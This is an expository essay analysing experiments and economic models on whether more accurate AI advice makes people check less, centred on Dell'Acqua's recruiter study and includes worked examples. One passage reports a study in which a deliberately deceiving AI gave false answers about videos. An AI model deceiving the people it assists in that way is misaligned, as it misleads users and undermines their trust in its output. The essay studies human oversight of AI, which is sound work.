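# Does human effort fall as AI assistance becomes more accurate? The experiments and what they show

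## What it means for effort to fall, and how effort is measured

Many people now make decisions with advice from an AI system, such as recruiters choosing whom to interview or fact-checkers judging whether a statement is true. The person makes the final decision, partly so that somebody can catch the system's mistakes. But checking takes effort, and the more often the advice is right, the less often checking finds a mistake. Some researchers conclude that an organisation can get better decisions from a less accurate AI, because people who distrust it a little keep checking.

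The best-known evidence comes from hiring. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua paid professional recruiters to screen job applications and gave some of them an algorithm's recommendations. One group read in its instructions that the algorithm was right about 75% of the time. Another group had a better algorithm and read that it was right about 85% of the time. Recruiters with the better algorithm could do well by accepting every recommendation without looking at any applications. Yet Dell'Acqua reported that recruiters with the 75% algorithm made slightly better decisions on average.

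For worse advice to produce better decisions in this way, three things have to be true:

1. Higher accuracy lowers the person's effort.
2. Lower effort lets through errors that the person would otherwise have caught.
3. Those extra errors outnumber the ones that the better AI would have kept out of the final decisions if the person had gone on checking as carefully as before.

People can work less without missing more of the AI's errors, and they can miss a larger share of those errors without making worse final decisions, so each claim needs its own evidence. Timing people can show that they worked less. To test whether they missed more errors, an experimenter has to know which pieces of advice were wrong and count how many the person corrected. Even a clear rise in the share of errors missed doesn't show whether final decisions got worse, because a better AI makes fewer errors.

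"Effort" here means the time and attention a person gives to a case, and how much information they look for. Effort crowd-out is a fall in that effort caused by the AI's advice.

### Stand-alone and joint accuracy

An AI's stand-alone accuracy is the share of cases it gets right when people use its output unchanged. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's advice. Joint accuracy depends mostly on stand-alone accuracy and the detection rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the person catches and corrects.

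Suppose for now that the recruiter reviews 100 applications and never overturns a correct recommendation. With the 75% algorithm, she checks carefully and catches 60% of its errors. With the 85% algorithm, she checks less, and the result depends on how much less.

| | 75% algorithm, 60% of errors caught | 85% algorithm, 40% of errors caught | 85% algorithm, 20% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
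| Errors in the advice | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Errors caught | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Errors let through | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Joint accuracy | 90% | 91% | 88% |

In the middle column, the recruiter is less careful and her detection rate drops by a third, but her decisions are still better than before because the algorithm's improvement more than makes up for her reduced checking. The better algorithm makes her decisions worse only in the right-hand column, where her detection rate drops by two thirds.

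Real people also overturn good advice. An override is any final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, and it can repair a mistake or create one. Write *A* for stand-alone accuracy, *d* for the detection rate and *s* for the share of correct recommendations that the person wrongly overrides. When each case has only two possible answers, then

joint accuracy = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *d* − *A* × *s*.

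If the recruiter with the 75% algorithm wrongly overrides 5 of its 75 correct recommendations, her joint accuracy drops from 90% to 85%. Overreliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, keeps *d* low. Under-response, which means giving the advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, tends to push *s* up. To do better than the AI alone, the person usually needs private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the AI lacks.

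In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. They got 73.5% right, and would have got 73.3% right by always following the AI. The figures are close even though participants didn't simply copy the AI. They did better than it on statements where it was unsure and worse where it was confident, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

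### Which experiments test the claim

Most experiments on AI assistance are access experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. In accuracy experiments, researchers randomly vary how accurate the AI is. Only accuracy experiments directly test whether more accurate AI makes people try less.

In an access experiment, people with the AI read a suggestion and decide what to do with it, while people without it have to work out an answer from scratch. Because the tasks differ, less time spent with the AI could mean that people trust it too much, or only that it did part of the work. The experiment also tests the AI at a single level of accuracy, so it can't show how effort would change if the AI were more accurate.

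*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) has elements of both designs. Its participants answered questions about videos with a helpful AI, a deceiving AI or no AI. AI assistance generally saved time, but with the deceiving AI the saving shrank to 24.1% on long videos, and on short videos people took 1.5% longer than those with no AI. The researchers suggest that some participants grew suspicious and spent time verifying the answers. That would fit the idea that people put in more effort when the advice is worse, although comparing a helpful AI with a deceiving one is much cruder than comparing 75% accuracy with 85%.

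How much people check an AI's work presumably depends on how accurate they believe it is, which can differ from its actual accuracy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) separated the two in a small experiment that used AI models as reviewers, checking figures in briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When reviewers were told the drafter's true error rate, they checked more as that rate rose. When they were told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, they checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they were told the true rate. The experiment shows unusually clearly how believed accuracy affects checking and, in turn, missed errors. But it isn't evidence about humans, who get bored and tired and may not weigh the effort of checking against its benefits so closely.

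"Effort fell" can also mean either that people work less than they would with a worse AI or that they work less than they would with no AI. Dell'Acqua's experiment permits both comparisons because it included recruiters with no algorithm. Measured by time per application, recruiters with the better algorithm tried less hard than those with the worse one, but about as hard as those with none. Recruiters working alone spent an average of 20.2 seconds on an application. Those with the 85% algorithm spent about 1.5 seconds less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, while those with the 75% algorithm spent nine to ten seconds more.

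The HBS AI Institute's 2026 summary for managers, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, reports that recruiters with better AI moved faster and delegated more. They were faster than recruiters with the 75% algorithm, but not detectably faster than recruiters with no AI. The comparison with no AI seems more relevant to whether AI makes a team lazy.

### Seconds, clicks and questionnaires

Researchers can't observe effort directly, so they infer it, most commonly from the number of seconds a person spends on a case. Time is easy to record and hard to fake, but it is a noisy measure, partly because it includes interruptions such as phone calls. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people spent an average of 46.8 seconds per statement, with a standard deviation of 44 seconds, even after the researchers trimmed the extremes.

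A more serious problem is that time can fall because the work has become more efficient. Dell'Acqua's recruiters sped up in the second half of their task without becoming less accurate, which he attributed partly to learning. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people review default judgments, the rulings a court makes against a defendant who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. With the tool, reviewers spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. That is hard to call carelessness, but the rise in accuracy doesn't show how carefully they checked, since good advice can improve the results of someone who has become less careful (as in the middle column of the table above). To find out, we would need to know how many of the tool's mistakes they caught.

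Lijo contrasts a "stopwatch" view of saved time with a "ledger" view, in which minutes saved mean little until someone compares them with the errors that went undetected.

Clicks come closer than time to measuring information search. Dell'Acqua's platform hid each application's details behind buttons and counted each recruiter's clicks. A click shows that a recruiter opened a section, but not that she read it. The groups with the 75% and 85% algorithms differed by more than ten seconds per application but showed no statistically detectable difference in clicks. The recruiters with the weaker algorithm may have read the same material more closely, or they may just have hesitated for longer over advice they didn't trust.

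Clicks can also miss much of the searching people do. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a Google link for each statement and asked them afterwards whether they had used any outside source. Participants clicked the link for 36.0% of statements but reported using outside sources for 63.7%. Even if participants reported every search they made through the link, the click count would miss more than two fifths of the reported searches. However, some participants may have reported searches they never made.

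The remaining method is to ask people how hard they worked. Dell'Acqua's closing questionnaire asked recruiters how far they agreed that they had "exerted maximum effort in this task". A freelancer who hopes for more work from the same client has a reason to agree. Answers about mental load are less likely to be biased in this way, and two May 2026 studies of short tasks, both by the same team, compare such answers with how long people spent on the tasks.

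The larger of the two, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 1,001 American adults to do small tasks alone or with OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding another word for "enjoy" and summarising a paragraph. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took. Afterwards, participants answered five questions from the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, on a 7-point scale.

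Average reported load fell from 2.35 without the chatbot to 1.76 with it. Average time per task was 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, people using AI were 10 seconds slower. This is partly because they spent longer writing the request (48.7 seconds on average, across all the tasks) than reading and using the reply (37.6 seconds). They could check the reply only during that second period, so total time per task is a poor measure of how closely people examined what the AI gave them.

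The load score also measures things other than effort. Its five items cover how mentally demanding the task was, how rushed it felt, how successful the person was, how hard they had to work, and how insecure or stressed they felt. With AI, mental demand and hard work each dropped by about 0.95 points, while the other three items improved by only 0.3 to 0.4. The average of 0.59 therefore understates the change in the two items closest to effort, because it includes items that are more like measures of comfort.

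The other study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, had 1,237 participants and a similar design. Again, time did not differ overall and reported load fell, by 0.61 points. The correlation between time and reported load was only 0.26, so each accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in the other. The studies also found different effects when participants pasted the task straight into the chatbot, one of the lowest-effort ways to use it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, pasting cut completion time from 102.0 to 66.2 seconds with no significant change in load, whereas in the other study it lowered load a little with no significant change in time.

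Both are access experiments with a single chatbot, so they can't show whether a more accurate one would have lowered effort further. They also can't show whether the easier work let mistakes through, because the researchers removed wrong and low-quality answers before comparing time and load. They do show that people can feel they are doing much less while the time they take barely changes, so the conclusion about whether effort fell depends on which of the two is measured.

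Random assignment also mattered. In a separate part of *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly higher load than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). People may have turned to the chatbot when they were already finding a task hard. A survey that only compared users with non-users would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

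People's own estimates of the time AI saves them can't replace measured times either. The 600 people whom Yu and colleagues asked to predict how long the tasks would take expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5. In the companion study, people also underestimated AI-assisted time by almost a minute, although they predicted their unaided time well. A little practice didn't correct the error. Participants who had just done two tasks with AI were less inclined to agree that easy tasks go faster without it than those who had worked alone.

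## Why people check less when advice is usually right

Better advice leaves people fewer mistakes to find, and economic models can show how much that should reduce their effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that must decide whether an employee or an AI gets the final say.

The firm must choose a project. One is best for the firm, another is best for the employee, and a third would be so bad for both that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The AI learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The employee learns it with probability *e*, and a higher *e* takes more effort. She chooses how hard to work before she knows whether the AI has succeeded.

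If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. She therefore works until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*) × *b*, where *b* is what her favourite project is worth to her. As *E* rises, this product shrinks, so she works less. If she has the final say, she works harder because she can pick her favourite even when the AI has succeeded. But her effort still falls as the AI improves, since she can use its suggestion if she finds nothing herself. Economists call AI quality and human effort "substitutes" when more of one reduces the reason to supply the other.

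A firm may therefore want to leave people in charge even where the AI would choose better, because authority motivates them to pay attention, as Athey told Miller (2020) in an interview for Stanford's business school. A better AI can also hurt the firm, because although it finds the right project more often, the employee is less likely to have found anything when it fails. Athey and colleagues prove that the firm still gains from every improvement if the employee's effort responds weakly enough to the AI's quality, or if her favourite project is of little use to the firm.

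A numerical example from Athey and colleagues shows how using an AI can leave a firm worse off. Suppose that effort costs *e*²/2, that *b* is 1, and that the employee and the firm want the same project. With the AI in charge, the employee sets *e* = 1 − *E*, and the firm gets the right project with probability *E* + (1 − *E*)². This probability is 100% with no AI, 75% with an AI that succeeds half of the time, and about 81% with one that succeeds three quarters of the time. Any imperfect AI leaves this firm worse off than having none. Athey and colleagues conclude that some firms would choose an AI less reliable than the best available, or even one biased against the employee's preferences, to make her work harder.

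The example depends on an employee who always finds the right project on her own, so an AI can't improve her choices and can only distract her.

### Dell'Acqua's model

A recruiter usually reads the AI's advice before deciding how carefully to look at an application, so she can save her effort for the doubtful ones. Dell'Acqua's paper includes a model of this behavior.

Each candidate is either good or bad, and a share *p* of them are good. The AI gives each candidate a score *x* between 0 and 1. Among good candidates, scores follow the density *a* × *x*^(*a* − 1). Among bad candidates, they follow the mirror image, *a* × (1 − *x*)^(*a* − 1). *a* measures the AI's precision. When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so scores don't help distinguish them. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores cluster near 0.

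Bayes' rule turns the score into a posterior, which is the probability that the candidate is good given the score:

*P* = *p* × *x*^(*a* − 1) / [*p* × *x*^(*a* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)^(*a* − 1)].

The same score is stronger evidence when it comes from a more precise AI, so raising *a* moves the posterior closer to 1 for scores above one half and closer to 0 for scores below it.

The recruiter's payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can also check whether the candidate is good, which tells her for certain but takes effort that lowers her payoff by *C*, a number between 0 and 1/2. If she checks, she gets 1 − *C*. If she doesn't, she goes with the likelier answer and is right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger, where *P* is the posterior probability that the candidate is good. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*.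 If *C* is 0.2, she checks candidates whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%, and accepts or rejects the others based on the AI's advice.

Under this rule, effort depends on how confident the AI is in each case. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers tried less when the AI showed them a confident prediction.

Dell'Acqua's first theorem is that a more precise AI can make joint decisions less accurate. The recruiter makes no mistakes if the AI is useless, because she checks everybody, or if it is perfect, because she doesn't need to check anybody. With any AI in between, she skips the check when a score is extreme enough, and she misjudges some of those candidates. As the AI becomes more precise, joint accuracy therefore follows a U shape, falling from 100% and then climbing back to 100%.

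The proof's formula for joint accuracy appears to contain a slip. When a candidate has a low posterior probability *P* of being good and the recruiter doesn't check, she rejects the candidate and is right with probability 1 − *P*, but the formula uses *P*. As printed, it would give a very low joint accuracy for an almost perfect AI, although the surrounding text correctly says accuracy is near 100%. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, and joint accuracy is easy to derive directly when half of the candidates are good.

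Let *t* be the score at which the posterior reaches 1 − *C*. It solves

(*t* / (1 − *t*))^(*a* − 1) = (1 − *C*) / *C*.

By symmetry, the posterior falls to *C* at a score of 1 − *t*. A mistake survives only if a good candidate scores below 1 − *t* or a bad one scores above *t*. Each of these has probability (1 − *t*)^*a*, so

joint accuracy = 1 − (1 − *t*)^*a*.

If the AI works alone and recommends everyone who scores above one half, it is right with probability 1 − (1/2)^*a*. The share of candidates the recruiter leaves unchecked is 1 − *t*^*a* + (1 − *t*)^*a*.

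### A worked example

Dell'Acqua gives no numerical example, so the numbers below are new calculations from his assumptions, with half of the candidates good and an effort cost of 0.2.

An AI that is right 75% of the time has *a* = 2. The posterior then equals the score, and all scores are equally common. The recruiter skips the check for scores below 0.2 and above 0.8, which covers 40% of candidates. The AI is right on 90% of those, so 4% of all decisions are wrong and joint accuracy is 96%.

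When the AI is right 85% of the time, *a* is about 2.74 and *t* drops from 0.8 to about 0.69. She now leaves 68% of candidates unchecked. The AI judges 94% of these correctly, a higher share than before, but there are many more of them. Joint accuracy is 95.9%.

| AI alone | Candidates left unchecked | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 2% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 25% | 97.0% |
| 75% | 40% | 96.0% |
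| 80% | 55% | 95.6% |
| 85% | 68% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 96.8% |
| 95% | 91% | 98.2% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, the share of candidates she checks falls from 60% to 32%, and her detection rate falls from 84% to 73%. Yet joint accuracy barely changes, so effort can fall a lot with almost no change in decisions, even in a model designed to show the danger.

Whether the better AI slightly raises or lowers joint accuracy depends on the burden of checking. With a burden of 0.1, joint accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.4%. With a burden of 0.3, it rises from 91.0% to 92.9%. The model predicts less checking with the better AI in all three cases, but it can't predict which of Dell'Acqua's two algorithms should have produced the better decisions unless we know how burdensome his recruiters found the work.

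The drop can be much steeper if the AI gives only a yes or a no, with no indication of how sure it is. Suppose, as before, that the recruiter finds checking worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 20%. With the 75% AI, each recommendation has a 25% chance of being wrong, so she checks them all and gets everything right. With the 85% AI, that chance falls to 15%, so she checks none and gets 85% right. A graded score makes the drop smaller because she can keep checking the doubtful cases. An AI that shows its uncertainty may therefore need less protection against lazy users.

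A better AI does not always reduce checking. In Dell'Acqua's proof, the recruiter with a useless AI checks everybody only because the share of good candidates lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Suppose that only 10% are good and the checking cost *C* is still 0.2. Without an AI, she would reject everyone without checking and be right 90% of the time. The 75% AI (*a* = 2) gives some candidates scores high enough to be worth checking. She checks about 13% of all candidates, and joint accuracy rises to about 95%. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, reach a related result in a different model, where highly accurate machine input can lead people to think harder when they are most stretched, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. Recruiters often face similar conditions, with many mostly unsuitable applications and too little time to read them.

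### The user gains even when the firm loses

In Dell'Acqua's model, a rational person can make worse decisions after receiving better information, but she is never worse off. For any share of bad candidates she is willing to let through, a more precise AI lets her turn away fewer good ones. She cares about accuracy minus a penalty for her effort. In the worked example, that figure rises from 0.84 with the 75% AI to about 0.90 with the 85% AI, because she checks about half as many candidates. If the firm looks only at her decisions, it sees accuracy fall from 96.0% to 95.9%.

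This also limits how much accuracy can fall when the AI improves. Her accuracy minus her effort can't fall, so she can't lose more accuracy than she saves in effort. She checks each candidate at most once, and a check takes effort *C*, so joint accuracy can't drop by more than *C*. When *C* is 0.2, the limit is 20 percentage points. The yes-or-no version loses 15 points, and the version with graded scores loses at most 4.4 points compared with having no AI.

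A *C* of 0.2 means that a check is as unpleasant to the recruiter as losing a fifth of what a correct decision is worth to her. If a check takes only a few seconds and she cares about the result, *C* is small and a better AI can do little harm. Large losses occur only if *C* is large and the firm still wants her to check, which might happen when a mistake hurts the firm a lot and her very little. Paying her for accuracy would narrow that gap. A firm that pays by the hour also saves money when she works faster, so even a real drop in accuracy may leave it better off.

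Economists have studied the same mismatch without any AI. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) consider an adviser who wants someone to decide well but ignores how much attention this takes. They show that when a decision involves several issues, the adviser can do better by withholding some information so that the other person attends to the rest. With a single issue, full information is always best. Dell'Acqua's recruiter faces only one issue, whether the candidate is good, yet better information can still hurt. The results differ because the adviser's information takes effort to absorb, whereas the recruiter reads the AI's score without effort and uses it to avoid a separate check that does take effort.

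The limit of *C* also depends on effort being a single check that she either does or skips. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets people choose how much effort to put in. If the AI always works, people do less, but productivity never falls, because they add to the AI's contribution until more effort stops being worthwhile. Productivity can fall if the AI sometimes fails to help and people must commit their effort before they know whether it has. Making the AI more capable when it works, but no more reliable, can then lead people to put in less effort, leaving them with too little when it fails. Aouad and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of productivity can be arbitrarily large.

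This is consistent with Dell'Acqua's limit. A person who correctly judges the AI still loses no more in output than she saves in effort, though in this version there is no ceiling on how much effort she can save. Losses could also build up over time. Aouad and colleagues model skills as fading when people stop practising, and they report that similar declines can arise even when the saved effort is counted as a benefit.

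People can also spend the time they save on one case on another, a benefit that accuracy per case doesn't measure. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with a fixed number of hours who sets up a project, lets an AI attempt it, and then chooses how long to review the result. She wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. If she judges the AI correctly, she always completes more of them with a more capable AI.

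In Qi and Wang's equations, the share of projects that succeed can fall even as the total number of successes rises. Suppose that setting up a project takes one unit of time. With an AI that contributes nothing, the worker's best plan is to spend about 1.15 more units on each project after setting it up, and 68% succeed. With an AI that succeeds half of the time by itself, her best plan is to set up each project and skip the review. Only 50% of projects now succeed, but she completes more than twice as many, so total successes rise by 57%. The AI has made her both more careless and far more productive, and which matters more depends on how much harm a failed project does. Qi and Wang assume that a failed project merely earns nothing, which is reasonable for a draft that nobody uses but much less so for a missed tumour.

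### If checking doesn't guarantee the right answer

Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always gets the right answer. He says he chose this for simplicity, and that if checking were fallible, "the core tension" would remain but the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped. But the recruiters in his experiment who had no algorithm were right only about 72% of the time.

Suppose the recruiter's checks are right 72% of the time, whoever the candidate is, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. A check can then improve her decision only when the AI is less than 72% sure. If the effort of checking is set at 0.2, a check is worthwhile only when the AI is at most 52% sure, which hardly ever happens. The table compares this recruiter with a tireless one who checks whenever checking could help.

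| AI alone | Joint accuracy, checking only when worth the cost | Joint accuracy, checking whenever it could help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 55% | 60.6% | 72.0% |
| 75% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| 85% | 85.4% | 87.4% |

Dell'Acqua is right that the tension remains. When a useless AI becomes slightly informative, the recruiter stops relying on her own judgement, which is 72% accurate, and follows the AI, which is easier but much less accurate. Joint accuracy drops by more than 11 points. But the harm now comes from AI that is barely better than a coin toss. In the range Dell'Acqua tested, raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% improves decisions by almost ten points.

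On these assumptions, recruiters would do better with the more accurate AI even if they stopped checking its advice. A recruiter who makes full effort with the 75%-accurate AI gets 79.8% right, while one who accepts every recommendation from the 85%-accurate AI gets 85% right.

The example from Athey and colleagues changes in the same way if the employee is less motivated and finds the right project 72% of the time when working alone. The firm then does worst with an AI that succeeds about 31% of the time, and any AI that succeeds more than about 61% of the time is better than none.

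Still, a recruiter who is right 72% of the time on average can have a great deal of information that the AI lacks. A recruiter who, after checking, is certain of the answer for 44% of candidates and guesses blindly on the other 56% would also be right 72% of the time on her own. If she checks everyone and follows the 75% AI only where she is uncertain, she gets 86% right, compared with 85% if she accepts everything from the better AI.

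The weaker AI does only slightly better, though, and only if the better AI makes the recruiter stop checking almost completely. If she still checked even a random sixth of candidates, the better AI would come out ahead. Whether a weaker AI can produce better results therefore depends heavily on whether people know things the AI doesn't, and recognize when they do. Dell'Acqua gives weight to this private information in his verbal argument, but his formal model leaves it out by assuming that effort reveals everything.

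### Underrating the AI

 

The calculations so far assume that people know how accurate the AI is. Dell'Acqua's second theorem drops that assumption. In it, algorithm aversion, the tendency to think an algorithm less accurate than it is, makes joint decisions more accurate. A recruiter who underrates the AI treats its scores as weaker evidence, so she is unsure about more candidates and checks more of them. Since a check always gives the right answer in his model, the extra checks can only remove errors.

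In the worked example, with a cost of 0.2 and infallible checking, suppose the AI is right 85% of the time but the recruiter believes the figure is 75%. She leaves 47% of candidates unchecked instead of 68%, and joint accuracy rises from 95.9% to 98.8%. Her mistake benefits the firm but leaves her worse off, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra effort to her. On this account, the firm would not need to buy a worse AI, since it would do better with the more accurate AI and a recruiter who somewhat underestimates it than with a worse AI or a recruiter who judges the better one correctly.

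The theorem depends even more than the first one on checking being infallible. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his assumption rules out cases in which the AI is more accurate than an overconfident person who gives its advice too little weight. If the recruiter who is right 72% of the time thought the 85%-accurate AI was worthless, she would check everybody, rely on her own judgement and get 72% right, compared with 85.4% if she had judged the AI correctly. The firm would lose 13 points of accuracy as well as the time she spent checking.

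Extra checking also takes time away from other work. In the model by Qi and Wang, workers who underrate the AI spend too long on each project and complete fewer successful ones than they would with accurate beliefs, although their output still grows as the AI improves. The firm may still earn more from them, because it pays for the AI on every project and so prefers fewer projects and more careful review than the workers would choose for themselves.

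Overrating the AI is more dangerous in their model. Workers then cut their review time too far, and over some range a more capable AI reduces the total number of successes. The workers would regret this loss, unlike the one in Dell'Acqua's first theorem, where the recruiter knows exactly how often the AI is wrong and decides that catching the remaining errors isn't worth her trouble.

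## The recruiter experiment: design and results

Dell'Acqua's model leaves open whether a better algorithm improves decisions. To find out, he hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform and randomly varied the quality of the AI they worked with.

The recruiters had all worked in HR for at least a year, and together they had completed more than 50,000 hours of work on the platform. Most were women (74%) and most were based in the United States (89%). The advertisement described an ordinary freelance job helping a consultancy choose applicants for a large client to interview. A real recruitment agency helped word it so that the job would seem credible.

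### The task

Each recruiter went through 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and could select as many applicants for interview as she liked. Her instructions were to judge only maths ability, because the client would deal with its other requirements separately. The buttons that opened each part of the CV didn't reveal much, and the advertisement included a warning that the firm had little information about each candidate.

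Recruiters judged only the applicants' maths ability, which made it possible to mark their decisions. Researchers usually can't tell whether a rejection was a mistake, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem by building the applications from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, which tested the maths of a representative sample of working-age people in 24 countries. An interview was the right decision if the person's maths ability was above a set threshold, and a rejection was right if it was below.

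Recruiters judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with the AI, if they had one. After each of these twelve, they learned whether they had been right. The instructions said this feedback was available because the company had already evaluated these applicants. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which recruiters received no feedback.

The eight practice cases let recruiters get used to the AI but gave them only a weak test of the accuracy figure in their instructions. On average, the 75% algorithm would make two mistakes in eight cases, and the 85% algorithm just over one. Recruiters' beliefs about their AI must therefore have come mostly from the instructions.

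Dell'Acqua paid each recruiter for an hour at her usual rate, which averaged $40.25, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The bonus was large compared with the wage but small per application. If it rose evenly with the number of right decisions among the 32 applications, each right decision was worth about 63 cents. Ten seconds of the average recruiter's time was worth about 11 cents, so spending ten more seconds on an application would be worthwhile only if it raised her chance of being right by about 18 percentage points.

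### Where the algorithms came from

The experiment had four groups of 45 or 46 recruiters. One group had no AI. Another had what Dell'Acqua calls "Perfect prediction", which was the right answer for each applicant rather than an algorithm's output. Recruiters in this group were told in their instructions that it was more than 99% accurate. The other two groups had the 85% and 75% algorithms, which he calls "Good AI" and "Bad AI".

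Both algorithms came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). In that experiment, about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them participants in a university bootcamp, wrote programs to predict people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer trained a program on a sample of the PIAAC data and applied it to 20,000 people who were not in that sample.

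The 85% algorithm was the most accurate of the engineers' programs, measured by mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual maths scores). The 75% algorithm combined two programs from the middle of the ranking, and its error was similar to that of programs at the 35th percentile. The percentile presumably counts from the best program, because if the two programs were combined by averaging their predictions, the resulting mean squared error can't have been larger than the average of their separate errors. "Bad AI" would then have been more accurate than most of the engineers' programs.

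In the earlier experiment, some engineers received training data that represented the population fairly, while others received a skewed sample. Unlike the recruiters, engineers with the better data put in more hours, and Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort. The results may differ because better data makes an hour of programming more productive, whereas a better recommendation leaves a recruiter with less to add.

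### Two ways to score a decision

Dell'Acqua registered two measures of accuracy before contacting any recruiters. The first records whether the decision to interview or reject was right. The second also takes into account the recruiters' confidence, which they rated after each decision on a five-step scale from "not confident at all" to "extremely confident". A right decision scores from 6 with no confidence to 10 with extreme confidence, while a wrong decision scores from 5 with no confidence down to 1 with extreme confidence.

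A recruiter can therefore raise her score without changing any decisions, by being more confident when she is right or less confident when she is wrong. This may help a firm that interviews the most promising applicants first, but a firm that uses only the yes-or-no decisions would interview the same people.

The main analysis excludes 19 recruiters who failed a simple attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 evaluations. Dropping inattentive people from a study of attention could hide the effect it is looking for, but the 19 were spread evenly across the groups, and Dell'Acqua reports consistent results when he includes them. He compared the groups with a regression that controls for differences between applications, how far through the task the recruiter was, and recruiter characteristics such as education and hourly rate.

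### How often recruiters followed the advice

Recruiters followed the AI's advice more often when it was more accurate. They followed the perfect algorithm about 85% of the time, the 85% algorithm 74% of the time and the 75% algorithm 53% of the time. Recruiters with the perfect algorithm had read that it was almost never wrong, but they still overrode it in about 15% of cases. Each override was a mistake, so they got only about 85% of their decisions right.

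The 53% figure is puzzling because recruiters with the 75% algorithm apparently followed its advice less often than they would have matched it by chance. A recruiter who never looked at the advice and got 72.3% of decisions right, as the group without AI did, would still agree with the algorithm about 61% of the time if her mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes. If both tended to go wrong on the same difficult applicants, they would agree even more often. Either many recruiters deliberately contradicted the algorithm, or the paper's measure of following is stricter than agreement on the final decision.

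The puzzle matters because Dell'Acqua doesn't report what share of the AI's errors each group caught. When a decision has only two possible answers, that share can be calculated from the AI's accuracy, the recruiters' accuracy and how often they followed the advice. Taken at face value, the published figures imply that recruiters caught about 95% of the errors made by the 75% accurate algorithm but only 52% of those made by the 85% accurate one. They also imply that recruiters overrode 31% of the less accurate algorithm's correct recommendations and 22% of the more accurate one's.

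It's hard to believe that recruiters who got 72.3% right on their own caught 95% of the weaker algorithm's mistakes, particularly as their instructions described those mistakes as close calls. Both that detection rate and the 52% rate for the better algorithm depend on the 53% figure being reliable. If the rates are accurate, the drop would be strong evidence that people catch a smaller share of their AI's errors when it improves.

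### Accuracy, confidence and time

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Collins (2024) calculated the share of correct decisions in each group by adding each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI. The table uses the same method for every outcome.

| | No AI | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
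| Ten-point score | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

On average, AI assistance raised the share of correct decisions by 5.9 percentage points. Most of this gain came from the perfect advice, which no real firm could buy and which raised the share by 12.5 points. The 75%-accurate algorithm raised it by 3.1 points and the 85%-accurate algorithm by 2.1.

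The main finding is the gap between these last two groups. Their rates of correct decisions differ by one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Their scores on the ten-point measure differ by 0.21, which is borderline statistically significant. Adjusting for each recruiter's experience and accuracy on the first four applications hardly changes either gap.

Most of the 0.21-point gap in the ten-point score seems to come from the 75% algorithm helping recruiters judge how sure to be, rather than helping them choose applicants. If recruiters without AI were equally confident whether right or wrong, their average score of 7.08 implies an average confidence of about 4 out of 5. At that level, turning a wrong decision into a right one adds about 7 points, so one more right decision in a hundred raises the average score by about 0.07, a third of the gap. Even if every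 recruiter had been extremely confident in every decision, the extra right decisions would account for only 0.09 of the gap. The rest must come from how well recruiters' confidence matched their accuracy.

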